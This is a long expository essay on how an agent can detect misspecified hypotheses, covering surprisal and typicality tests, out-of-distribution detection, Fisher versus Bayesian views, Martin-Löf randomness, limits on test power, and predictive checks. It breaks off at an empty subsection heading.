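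Simple data can have a high likelihood under a coin hypothesis. Under "30% heads", the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 tails, with a surprisal of only 51 bits. But its probability is still about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so nobody who believes the hypothesis should expect to see it. Even a sequence with 10 heads in 100 flips has a surprisal of 63.7 bits, which is 4.4 standard deviations below the expected surprisal. A hypothesis can therefore be wrong when surprisal is much lower than expected, but Arbital's definition of strict confusion covers only surprisal that is too high.

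### Testing whether inputs are typical

The typical set of a distribution contains the outcomes whose surprisal is close to the entropy. In high dimensions, this set may lie far from the point of highest density. A standard bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions is densest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that this explains the result with house numbers. One of their earlier models, trained on clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but never generated one.

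Their test is a two-sided version of the coin calculation. It takes a batch of inputs, computes their average surprisal, and measures how far this is from the model's entropy in either direction. They estimate the entropy from the training images, and they set the threshold by drawing many batches from familiar images that the model did not train on. These are some of the results:

| Training images | Foreign images | Flagged in batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
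|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Clothing | Letters in various fonts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first two rows, which are for Glow, evidence accumulates with the number of observations, as it does for the coin. In the third row, which is for a different model, PixelCNN, larger batches don't help. The letters have almost the same distribution of surprisal as the clothing, and the test flags them less often than it flags new pictures of clothing. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average surprisal was closer to the expected value on CIFAR-10 photographs than on new faces. A typical surprisal therefore doesn't show that an input came from the familiar source.

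### When detection is possible in principle

A better score might fix some of these failures, but no score can work in every case. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is impossible in general when familiar and foreign inputs can overlap, since the same input could then have come from either source. They also prove that it is impossible in some cases without overlap. They find conditions under which detectors can succeed, such as when foreign images differ clearly in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

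*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens one of the negative results. A learner cannot always learn to separate familiar inputs from foreign ones, even if the two kinds never overlap and however many familiar examples it collects. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and foreign inputs.

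They show that detection becomes possible if a gap of at least some known width separates the two kinds of input, or if one of the two densities is smooth enough. When there is a gap, their method considers every scenario that fits the examples and accepts a new input only if it isn't foreign in any of them. They suggest that practical detectors do reasonably well because real data often have properties like these. But a gap or a smooth density is itself an assumption about the world, so a detector that relies on one needs its own hypothesis set, which can also be wrong.

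### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores don't measure whether an input is foreign. Distance in feature space measures whether the classifier represents the input in an unusual way, but a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored a familiar image as more familiar than a dog only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, because the network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats.

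Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels to use. A photograph that contains both a desk and a lamp can make it unsure even if the training data contain many such photographs. Conversely, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog. In tests on 14 networks, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that detectors accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of foreign images.

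Bayesian methods don't solve this. They add the agent's uncertainty about the network's parameters to the score, but that uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate. In one experiment, detection got worse with more training data. The same effect makes the coin agent confident in "30% heads".

Generative models have a different problem, because the probability that an input is foreign depends on how likely a foreign source is to produce it, and a model of familiar inputs contains no information about that. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign numbers follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally strange. Given one number of each kind, it ranks the foreign one as stranger about 86% of the time. A detector that treats larger numbers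 as stranger is right 92% of the time, but choosing it requires knowing where the foreign numbers lie.

Li and colleagues accept that training on a wide range of classes generally improves detection, so their argument is more convincing as an account of what the scores mean than as a case against ever using them. A high score is a reason to look more closely at an input, but a low score is weak evidence that the input is familiar.

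### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong hypotheses

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not tell an agent whether its hypotheses are right, because either problem can occur without the other:

| | Hypotheses right | Hypotheses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A coin lands heads 30% of the time, as one of the agent's hypotheses predicts. | A fair coin gives ordinary heads and tails, but the agent considers only 30% and 80%. |
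| **Unfamiliar input** | A program that learned to read handwritten digits sees a typed 7 and reads it correctly. | A classifier that knows only cats and dogs sees an airplane and calls it a dog. |

A perfect detector would flag the typed 7 and the airplane. It would pass every flip of the fair coin, since the agent has seen heads and tails before. Flagging the typed 7 is harmless if someone checks it, but training a classifier to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on them. When Li and colleagues trained a network this way, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

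A surprisal test would detect the fair coin after enough flips, because the agent observes how each flip lands. The classifier usually doesn't receive the correct labels for its photographs. A correct label of "airplane" for this photograph would refute every hypothesis the classifier has, since they all give "airplane" a probability of zero. Without the label, the only evidence is the photograph itself, which is why people use out-of-distribution detectors despite their faults.

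## Can an agent reject its hypotheses before it has a better one?

A surprisal test can provide evidence against "30% heads" even if the agent has never thought of a fair coin. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a result is enough to reject a hypothesis. Ronald Fisher, who did much to make significance tests routine in science, held that it is. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that one should reject a hypothesis only for a better one. Christensen, in *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes*, counts the wider dispute between Fisher and almost all Bayesians among the famous controversies in statistics.

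### Fisher's argument and the Bayesian reply

A significance test in Fisher's style needs only one hypothesis and one test statistic, which is a number computed from the data, such as the count of heads. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. When the p-value is very small, Fisher reasoned, "Either an exceedingly rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia entry that quotes the remark, compares this to the logical rule that a theory is false if something it implies is false.

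For 50 heads in 100 flips, the p-value is about 1 in 45,000 under "30% heads" and 1 in 47 billion under "80% heads". By Fisher's reasoning, the agent should reject both. But a result that is improbable under a hypothesis is weaker evidence against it than a result that is impossible under it. According to the encyclopedia entry, a low probability under a hypothesis counts seriously against it only if it is low relative to the probability under the alternative. The 50 heads favour "30% heads" over "80% heads" by 800,000 to 1, so by this standard an agent with only these two hypotheses has to treat the result as strong support for "30% heads", even though it is very improbable under both.

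Jeffreys also complained that a p-value includes outcomes more extreme than the observed one, so a hypothesis can fail because of results that never happened. In an example from Arbital, someone flips five heads and then a tail. If the plan was to flip six times and count the tails, a fair coin gives one tail or none 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, a fair coin takes six or more flips only 1 time in 32, or 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the same six flips count against the fair coin only under the second plan. Comparing likelihoods gives the same answer under both plans.

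Jeffreys observed that at every date in the history of gravitational theory, a significance test would have rejected every available law and left astronomers with none. For example, they knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, but they kept the theory until Einstein's replaced it in 1915.

This history supports both sides, because "reject" can mean finding that a theory doesn't fit or ceasing to use it. Astronomers noticed the misfit without having a better theory, as Fisher would have expected, and they kept using Newton's theory, as Jeffreys would have advised. Similarly, the statistician Andrew Gelman says he checks for problems in a model he would already like to use, and sometimes keeps a flawed model until he can see how to improve it. In the discussion of his post, the philosopher Deborah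 Mayo points out that a failed check doesn't justify any particular replacement, since many changes could repair the fit. That is a good reason to separate detecting an error from correcting it.

Gelman credits the approach partly to Jaynes. In an example from his book, Jaynes starts with a model that gives the probability of each face of a die from first principles, finds that data contradict it, and expands the model. So Jaynes, too, used data to find a problem before he had decided how to fix it, despite what he said about alternatives.

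### Hypotheses held in reserve

Jaynes defends the Bayesian position by arguing that people usually have more alternatives than they write down. He illustrates this in *Probability Theory* with experiments from the 1940s, in which the British researcher S. G. Soal tested Gloria Stewart for telepathy. She tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right in 9,410 of 37,100 trials, when the expected number by chance is 7,420. The difference is 25.8 standard deviations, and the probability of getting exactly 9,410 right by pure chance is about 10⁻¹³⁹.

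Jaynes did not conclude that Stewart was telepathic, because the data also support every other explanation that predicts about 25% correct guesses, such as a trick, faulty records or a careless procedure. Suppose a reader initially gives telepathy a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and some form of deception or error a probability of 10⁻³. Any hypothesis that predicts the right success rate gives the observed count a probability of about 0.005, so both explanations become far more probable than chance. But the data don't distinguish between them, so deception or error remains 10¹⁷ times more probable than telepathy. In 1978 Betty Markwick published evidence that Soal had manipulated the records of similar experiments with another subject.

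Jaynes points out that very surprising data can revive a hypothesis that everyone had dismissed. For example, suppose the agent adds "50% heads" to its original two hypotheses about the coin, but gives it a prior of only one in a million. The posterior of "50% heads" is about 1.2% after 50 heads in 100 flips, and about 98.7% after 100 heads in 200 flips. The tiny prior delays the discovery by perhaps a hundred flips.

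So an agent with a good reserve of improbable hypotheses may not need a separate test. Fisher's reasoning often seems convincing because a scientist who sees an absurdly improbable result already has some explanation in reserve, such as a broken instrument. But the original coin agent has no reserve, and Jaynes's account doesn't include a way for it to notice that it needs one.

### A pattern that passes the obvious tests

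A significance test needs no alternative hypothesis, but Arbital describes a case in which the obvious tests don't help. An agent believes a coin is fair, but the coin repeats the pattern tails, tails, heads, heads forever. After 100 flips, the likelihood ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that the coin follows this pattern over the fair-coin hypothesis, but the agent hasn't thought of the pattern hypothesis.

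The surprisal test fails because all sequences of 100 flips are equally surprising under the fair-coin hypothesis. Counting heads also fails, since half the flips are heads. Counting how often neighbouring flips differ would detect a coin that strictly alternates, but it fails here too, because 49 of the 99 neighbouring pairs differ and a fair coin would give 49.5 on average.

The repeating block TTHH contains each of the four possible pairs (TT, TH, HH and HT) exactly once, counting the pair that joins one block to the next. Any test based only on single flips or neighbouring pairs will therefore give almost exactly the result expected from a fair coin. An agent can detect the pattern by comparing flips that are two apart, because they always differ.

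But someone can then choose a pattern that passes this test as well. The block TTTHTHHH contains each of the eight possible triples once, so it passes any test based on three flips in a row. The table compares the two patterns over 100 flips:

| Test statistic | Fair coin, on average | TTHH repeated | TTTHTHHH repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under "50% heads" | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
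| Heads | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Neighbouring flips that differ, out of 99 | 49.5 | 49 | 49 |
| Flips two apart that differ, out of 98 | 49 | 98 | 49 |
| Flips eight apart that differ, out of 92 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

A block like this exists for every length, so every test based on a fixed number of consecutive flips has a strictly repeating pattern that passes it.

The choice of statistic therefore determines which alternatives the agent can detect. A test's power is the probability that it will reject the hypothesis if a particular alternative is true. Fisher disliked calculations of power but said that some tests were more sensitive than others. Senn (2015), in *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, quotes the statistician Jimmie Savage's suspicion that this "comes to very much the same thing as thinking about the power function". Savage is right about the mathematics, because a test is sensitive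 to some alternatives and not to others whether or not anyone has listed them. A defender of Fisher could answer that scientists often learn from experience which statistics are useful and only later work out which alternatives they detect, and this seems a fair description of scientific practice.

Jaynes proposed calculating how much better the best hypothesis in an explicit class of alternatives would do. For 50 heads in 100 flips, the best coin with a fixed bias beats "30% heads" by 12.6 bits, which is a clear warning. For the TTHH pattern, the best fixed bias is 50%, so the class offers no improvement over the fair-coin hypothesis. The agent would need a wider class to find the pattern.

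### The universal test

The widest useful class of patterns contains every pattern that a computer can find. In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf showed that a single test can cover all of them. He defined a test as a series of shrinking sets of sequences, where a computer program can list the members of each set. Under the hypothesis, the first set has probability at most 1/2, the second at most 1/4, and set number m at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence's score is the number of the smallest set that contains it, so a high score is unlikely if the hypothesis is true.

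It is possible to number all tests of this kind and combine them. The universal test puts a sequence in its set number m if test 1 gives the sequence a score of at least m + 1, or test 2 gives it at least m + 2, and so on. Under the hypothesis, the total probability of these sequences is at most

2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ

so the combination is itself a valid test. Its score is never more than 1 below that of test 1, 2 below that of test 2, or 1,000 below that of test 1,000. If any test on the list gives the data an ever higher score as flips accumulate, the universal test does too.

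Another way to express the same idea is to ask how briefly a program could describe the data. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence x. The randomness deficiency of x under a hypothesis P is

d(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

which is the surprisal minus the length of the shortest description. A large deficiency counts against the hypothesis because short descriptions are scarce. There are fewer than 2⁸¹ programs of 80 bits or less, but 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 flips. A fair coin therefore has less than one chance in 500,000 of producing a sequence that an 80-bit program can print.

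If a program that prints TTHH 25 times takes 40 bits, the deficiency under the fair-coin hypothesis is 60 bits. A program that prints 10,000 flips of the same pattern is only a few bits longer, because only the number of repeats changes, so the deficiency is nearly 10,000 bits.

The same measure detects the error in the original coin example. Most sequences from a fair coin have no description much shorter than the sequence itself. A typical run with 50 heads in 100 flips has a surprisal of 112.6 bits under "30% heads" and a shortest description of about 100 bits, so its deficiency is about 12.6 bits. The missing fair-coin hypothesis would reduce the surprisal by the same amount. The deficiency depends on the programming language used for descriptions, and switching languages could easily change it by more than 12.6 bits. But that change has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of flips,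 while the deficiency grows to about 1,260 bits after 10,000 flips.

The two numbers agree because the deficiency is the logarithm of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ divided by P(x), and 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ is roughly the probability that Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses gives to the data. The ideal test without a named alternative therefore compares the hypothesis with every computable alternative at once. This largely settles the theoretical dispute. As Fisher maintained, the agent doesn't need to have thought of a better hypothesis to reject its current one, but the evidence against the current one still comes from a comparison, as Jeffreys and Jaynes maintained.

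### Why no agent can run it

No program can calculate K(x) for every sequence x. Suppose one could, and that it was much shorter than a million bits. We could then write a second program that goes through all sequences in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. The second program would contain little more than the first program and the number one million, so it would also be shorter than a million bits. But then it would print a sequence that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If the first program is longer, the same argument works with a larger number.

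An agent can still estimate the deficiency from below. It can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and record the shortest one so far that prints the data. Each shorter program it finds raises the estimate. But an even shorter one may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish. So the agent may discover a pattern in its data, but in general it can't establish that there is none.

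File-compression software is a practical substitute. If a compressor shortens a record of supposedly fair flips by much more than chance allows, the record is strong evidence against the fair-coin hypothesis. A typical compressor exploits repetition, so it would easily shorten the TTHH sequence. But it wouldn't shorten the output of a good cryptographic random-number generator, which can turn a secret key of 256 bits into a million apparently random flips. Those flips have a deficiency of nearly a million bits, yet if the generator is as secure as cryptographers believe, no test could detect it in a reasonable time.

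### Limits that apply to every test

Unlimited computing power would not make a test sensitive to everything. Suppose a test wrongly rejects a fair coin 1% of the time. All 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 flips are equally likely from a fair coin, so the test must reject 1% of them. Now imagine one machine for each sequence, which always produces that sequence. The test detects 1% of these machines, and a different test with the same error rate can only detect a different 1%. The universal test is more sensitive to machines with short descriptions, which is sensible if real processes tend to be simple.

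Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, proves similar results for the standard assumptions of statistical models. His theorems cover observations between 0 and 1, though they extend to other ranges, and they don't restrict how an assumption might fail. Under these conditions, data cannot in general show that a distribution is continuous, that observations are independent, or that independent observations all come from the same distribution. For example, no test of independence has power against dependence in general that exceeds its level, the rate at which it rejects when the observations are independent.

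Suppose someone records a trillion sequences of 100 fair coin flips, and a machine plays back one of them at random. The flips it plays are strongly dependent, because after about 50 of them usually only one recorded sequence still matches, and it determines the rest. But a test that rejects 5% of fresh sequences will also reject about 5% of the recordings, so an agent that sees only one run can't tell the machine from a fair coin. If it could watch two million runs, it would probably see a repeated sequence.

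Freedman concludes that data alone cannot validate the basic assumptions of regression, the standard method for relating one variable to others. He says the same about a common assumption in medical statistics, that a treatment multiplies the risk of death by the same factor at all times. Tests can still be useful. For example, if the agent suspects only that each flip tends to repeat the last, counting neighbouring pairs is a powerful test. In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman says that researchers should probably report such checks more often, but that the checks work only when the assumptions break down in a fairly localized way. Finding the right model also requires strong prior theory to narrow the possibilities.

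Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows that a limit remains even if the agent can assume its observations are independent. In his setting, the observations are numbers drawn independently from a single distribution, and the hypothesis specifies that distribution exactly. For instance, it might predict that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. This hypothesis can be wrong in infinitely many ways. High numbers might be more common than low ones, or the density might have any number of peaks.

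Janssen represents each kind of error as a direction, and calls two directions orthogonal if the corresponding errors are uncorrelated under the hypothesis. For a test with level α, and errors of size up to K, he proves that

Σ (power in direction i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

where the sum runs over any collection of orthogonal directions, and each term uses the error size at which the power differs most from α. The test's decision to reject or not has a variance of at most α(1 − α) if the hypothesis is true. Its extra power in a direction is the covariance between that decision and the likelihood ratio for that kind of error. The likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are independent, and a decision with limited variance can't be strongly correlated with many independent quantities at once.

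For example, suppose a test has a level of 5% and the errors have size 2. A two-sided test designed for one known direction would detect an error of that size about 52% of the time. The right-hand side of the inequality is 2.55, so no test can reach 50% power in more than 12 orthogonal directions, or 15% power in more than 254. In all but finitely many directions, any test will reject barely more often than it would if the hypothesis were true.

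This formula measures the size of an error relative to the amount of data. Janssen considers errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, and for one family of distributions he shows that the same limit holds at every n. A fixed error gets larger on this scale as n grows, so a test that has little power in a direction now can still detect the error eventually. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the observed and predicted shares of values below each point and uses the largest gap. With enough data it detects any fixed error in the distribution, but Janssen reports that it is roughly most sensitive to errors in the median.

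He advises statisticians to find out which errors their tests detect best and to choose tests for the errors that matter in their own problem. They still need to do this when they use the data to select a test. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds that no such adaptive test is best overall.

### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

An agent can't detect some errors however much data it has, because the wrong hypothesis gives every possible set of observations the same probability as the true process does. Suppose an urn contains one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". A machine draws a ball at random, reports the result, and returns the ball along with another of the same kind. After h heads in n draws, h + 1 of the n + 2 balls are marked "heads", so the probability of heads on the next draw is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is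 Laplace's rule of succession.

The same rule describes a coin whose bias someone chose at random between 0 and 100% and then kept fixed. Any given sequence is as probable with the urn as with the coin. For example, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for both. Each result from the urn changes the chances of later ones, but the coin's flips don't affect each other. Even with an unlimited number of complete runs, an observer couldn't tell which mechanism produced them.

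An agent that only forecasts the results doesn't need to know the mechanism, but an agent that intervenes does. If an agent secretly adds ten "heads" balls to the urn before the first draw, the chance of heads rises from 1/2 to 11/12, but an agent that believed in the coin would still forecast 1/2. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn of a similar problem with machine-learning models in physics, which can learn correlations that predict well without learning their causes, and then fail when conditions change.

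## How can data be checked against what the hypotheses predicted?

Working out a p-value for a count of heads takes one line of arithmetic, but few hypotheses are as simple as a coin's. An agent can usually get the same information by simulation. In a predictive check, it uses its hypotheses to generate artificial data and looks at whether the real data would stand out among them:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the agent's probabilities.
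2. Use that hypothesis to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute the test statistic for the simulated data.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Find the share of simulated values that are at least as extreme as the observed one.

That share is a predictive p-value. If it is very small, the hypotheses rarely produce data like the real data, at least in the respect the statistic measures.

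### Drawing from the prior or the posterior

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed drawing the hypotheses from the prior, which tests what the agent expected before it saw any data. Donald Rubin in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern in 1996, drew them from the posterior instead. This tests whether the hypotheses could produce the data again after the agent has learned from them. The probability of a simulated dataset y is

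P(y) = Σ P(h) × P(y | h)

in a prior check and

P(y | data) = Σ P(h | data) × P(y | h)

in a posterior check.

Suppose the coin agent has seen 50 heads in 100 flips and uses the number of heads as its statistic. In a posterior check, nearly every hypothesis drawn is "30% heads", and only about 1 simulated run in 43,000 has 50 heads or more. In a prior check, half of the runs have around 30 heads and half have around 80, so the p-value is about 0.5 and doesn't reveal the misfit, even though almost no run comes close to 50. A better statistic is the distance from the count to 30 or 80, whichever is nearer. The real count is 20 away, and only about 1 simulated run in 74,000 is at least that far from both.

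*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a similar problem in models of social networks. Some fitted models matched the observed statistics on average by generating a mixture of two very different kinds of network, neither of which looked like the real one. Simulations made this obvious before anyone had a better model.

### Twenty trials and three switches

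A posterior check can also find errors in an agent that considers every possible bias. *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* examines an example from a 2013 textbook by Gelman and colleagues. The data, written as coin flips, are two heads, five tails, five heads and eight tails, in that order. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and starts with all biases from 0 to 100% equally likely.

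There are 7 heads in 20 flips, so the posterior density of a bias θ is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³, and its average is 8/22, or 36%. The results come in long streaks, with only three switches between heads and tails. To check whether so few switches would be unusual if the flips were independent, the agent repeatedly draws a bias from the posterior, simulates 20 flips, and counts the switches. The simulated runs have 8.4 switches on average, and only 2.9% have three or fewer, so the agent has reason to doubt that the flips are independent.

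This works because the posterior depends only on the number of heads. The agent didn't use the order of the flips to estimate the bias, so the order can still differ from what the hypotheses predicted.

### Why fitting first makes a check lenient

The same agent would learn nothing by checking the number of heads. If all 20 flips landed heads, its posterior would move so far towards 100% that 51% of its simulated runs would also be all heads. Whatever the count, the simulated runs will tend to match it, because the agent has already used it to adjust its hypotheses. Statisticians call this the double use of the data.

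For other statistics the effect is partial, and we can calculate its size when there are plenty of data. Suppose the hypothesis set is well specified, and let r² be the share of the statistic's variance that fitting absorbs. The fitted prediction follows the observed statistic, so the gap between them has a variance of only 1 − r², in units of the statistic's own variance. The simulated values have a variance of 1 + r², because the agent is still unsure of the parameters. The z-scores from the check therefore have a variance of

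(1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

when they should have a variance of 1. If r² is one half, a check that supposedly gives false alarms 5% of the time gives them only 0.07% of the time. That might sound like an advantage, but the check is also less likely to notice a real error.

M. J. Bayarri and James Berger proposed a remedy in 2000. Before simulating, the agent removes the statistic's own contribution from the posterior. If T is the statistic, the agent draws hypotheses with probabilities proportional to

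P(h) × P(data | h) / P(T | h)

If T is the number of heads, the fraction is the same for every bias, because the order of independent flips carries no information about the bias. The agent is then left with its prior, so the check is the same as Box's. For other statistics, the agent still learns what it can from the rest of the data. But someone has to derive P(T | h) for each new model and statistic, and Li and Huggins (2022) report in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that, for this reason, remedies of this type don't seem to have caught on.

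### Checking data that the agent did not fit

An easier remedy is to fit the hypotheses to some of the data and check them against the rest. A cross-validated check leaves out one observation at a time, which can require a lot of computation and still doesn't guarantee accurate p-values. Li and Huggins divide the data only once, usually in half. The prediction then no longer depends on the statistic, so the prediction's error and the simulations both have a variance of 1 + r², and the p-values are accurate for large samples.

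They prove that this single split check will almost certainly detect an error, given enough data, if no hypothesis in the set can match the statistic's true average. If the nearest hypothesis does match it, more data may not help. For example, the earlier agent estimates an average and assumes that its measurements have a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of the average is accurate, so a check on the average can detect the wrong noise level only through the size of the fluctuations. For a check with a 5% false-alarm rate, the power approaches the probability that a standard normal variable lands more than 1.96/ρ from zero, where ρ is the true standard deviation divided by the assumed one. If the true standard deviation is 3, the power levels off at 51%. If it is 0.5, the power is below 0.01%, because the data then vary less than the agent assumes.

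The divided check solves this by splitting the data into many groups and running a single split check on each. If the hypotheses are right, the resulting p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Measurements that are too noisy give too many p-values near the ends, and measurements that are too regular give too many near the middle. The agent checks for an even spread with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Li and Huggins suggest using slightly fewer groups than the square root of the number of observations, so 5,000 observations would make 64 groups of about 78.

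They compared the methods on a model that assumes counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The simulated counts had the right mean and the wrong variance, and the test statistic was the average count. In this table, the single-split figures come from their formula and the others from their simulations:

| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Posterior check | Single split | Divided |
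|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | below 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | below 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| 21 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 201 | 0% | 89% | 100% |

The posterior check never detected the error, even when the variance was 201 times too large, but the statistic was poorly suited to detecting that error. When Li and Huggins used the average of the squared counts, which responds directly to the variance, the power of all three checks approached 100% in the most extreme case. An agent that suspects a particular error may gain more by choosing a better statistic than by splitting the data differently.

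The divided check also needs a lot of data, since each group has to be large enough to fit the hypotheses to. With 100 flips, the agent would have nine groups of about 11. Li and Huggins recommend the divided check for large datasets and subtle errors, and the single split for small datasets or bigger errors. They add that it can be useful for a check to miss small errors, because small errors are almost inevitable.

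The result of the check can also depend on how the agent splits the data. Suppose someone secretly swaps coins halfway through 100 flips, and the first 50 flips give 15 heads while the last 50 give 35. An agent that fits the first half expects about 15 heads in the second, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so 35 heads is a clear warning. If the agent fits every other flip, both halves have about 25 heads and the check passes. Li and Huggins suggest splitting by time when the agent will use its hypotheses to forecast far ahead, and interleaving when it only needs short-term predictions.

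Gelman doesn't consider the leniency of posterior checks a defect. He wants the p-value to be the posterior probability that replicated data would exceed the observed data, and it is, even if it wouldn't be evenly spread across repeated experiments. This is reasonable for a statistician who interprets several graphs, but an agent that has to raise an alarm by itself needs to know how often the alarm will be false. The split checks are better suited to that.

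### A wrong prior or a wrong likelihood

A failed prior check could mean that the agent's hypotheses are wrong, or that they include the truth and the agent gave it too little weight. In 2006 Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov described a way to separate the two. It relies on a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that contains everything the data can tell the agent about which of its hypotheses is true. For independent flips, the number of heads is sufficient. If T is such a statistic, then

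P(data) = P(data | T) × P(T)

The first factor is the same under every hypothesis, so it doesn't depend on the prior. The agent uses it to test the likelihood. It compares T with what the prior predicted only if the likelihood passes. A mismatch in that comparison is a prior-data conflict.

In the example with three switches, there are 77,520 ways to arrange 7 heads and 13 tails, all equally likely whatever the coin's bias. Only 164 of them (0.2%) have three switches or fewer, which is much stronger evidence against independence than the 2.9% from the posterior check. The posterior check gives a higher figure because it also simulates runs with other numbers of heads, and a run with very few heads can't have many switches. About 85% of its simulated runs with three switches or fewer have at most three heads.

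As an example of a prior-data conflict, suppose an agent considers every possible bias of a coin but starts out about 95% sure that it lands heads between 72% and 87% of the time. The agent then sees 50 heads in 100 flips, in an order that looks random. The prior predicted 80 heads with a standard deviation of 5.6, so the result is 5.3 standard deviations too low. The likelihood is fine, but the agent's updated estimate is 65%, which fits neither its original belief nor the flips. More data would correct this estimate, but would not correct for a missing hypothesis.

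The line between prior and likelihood depends partly on how we describe the agent. The agent that considers only 30% and 80% would pass the test of order and fail the test of the count, so the method would attribute the failure to its prior. That is correct if we describe the agent as considering every bias and giving zero probability to all but two. Gelman and Shalizi avoid having to draw the line by treating the prior and the likelihood together as the model, and testing both.

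### Hypotheses that exist only as simulators

Some hypotheses are available only as programs that simulate data. A cosmologist can simulate galaxies for any choice of physical constants, but usually can't calculate the probability that the simulation would produce exactly the galaxies we observe. Without this probability, called the likelihood, the agent can't apply Bayes' rule directly or measure surprisal. It can still simulate data, and researchers often train a neural network on the simulations to estimate the posterior.

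The agent can run some checks before it trains that network. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests plotting summary statistics of the simulated data and checking whether the observed values fall within their range. It also suggests training a density model on the simulations and checking whether the model assigns the real data an exceptionally low density. The plots can miss errors that appear only in combinations of statistics, and the density check can miss data that are too simple, as happened with the photographs of house numbers.

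*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) describes misspecification by a simulation-to-reality gap, which is the divergence between the true distribution of the data and the distribution the simulator produces when its parameters are drawn from the prior. This gap depends on what the agent counts as one piece of data. The coin agent's prior gives a single flip a 55% chance of heads. That is 5 percentage points from a fair coin and 25 points from a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, so the gap looks larger for the 30% coin, even though the agent has the right hypothesis for that coin. If one piece of data is a run of 100 flips, the KL divergence is about 12.7 bits for the fair coin and 1 bit for the 30% coin, so the gap is correctly larger for the fair coin.

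#### Classifiers and kernels

If nobody knows which statistic to use, the agent can train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), a review, explains that high accuracy on examples the classifier hasn't seen is a sign that the simulator is wrong, and credits the idea to Michael Gutmann and colleagues. If the real coin is fair and the simulator produces 30% heads, a classifier that sees one flip at a time can label heads "real" and tails "simulated" and be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

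A classifier can also find patterns that nobody thought of, if it sees enough of the data at once. Suppose the simulator produces fair flips and the real coin repeats the TTHH pattern, which no test on neighbouring pairs can detect. A classifier that sees three consecutive flips can label them "real" whenever the first and third differ, and be right 75% of the time.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets of data without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity score to any two pieces of data. If x and x′ are simulated and y and y′ are real, then

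MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. If the real and simulated data come from the same distribution, real data resemble simulated data as much as they resemble each other, and the result is zero. Suppose k is 1 for identical flips and 0 otherwise. Two flips from "30% heads" match 58% of the time, two fair flips match 50% of the time, and one of each matches 50% of the time, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.08. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the agent sets a threshold by computing the MMD for many simulated datasets.

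#### Learned summaries

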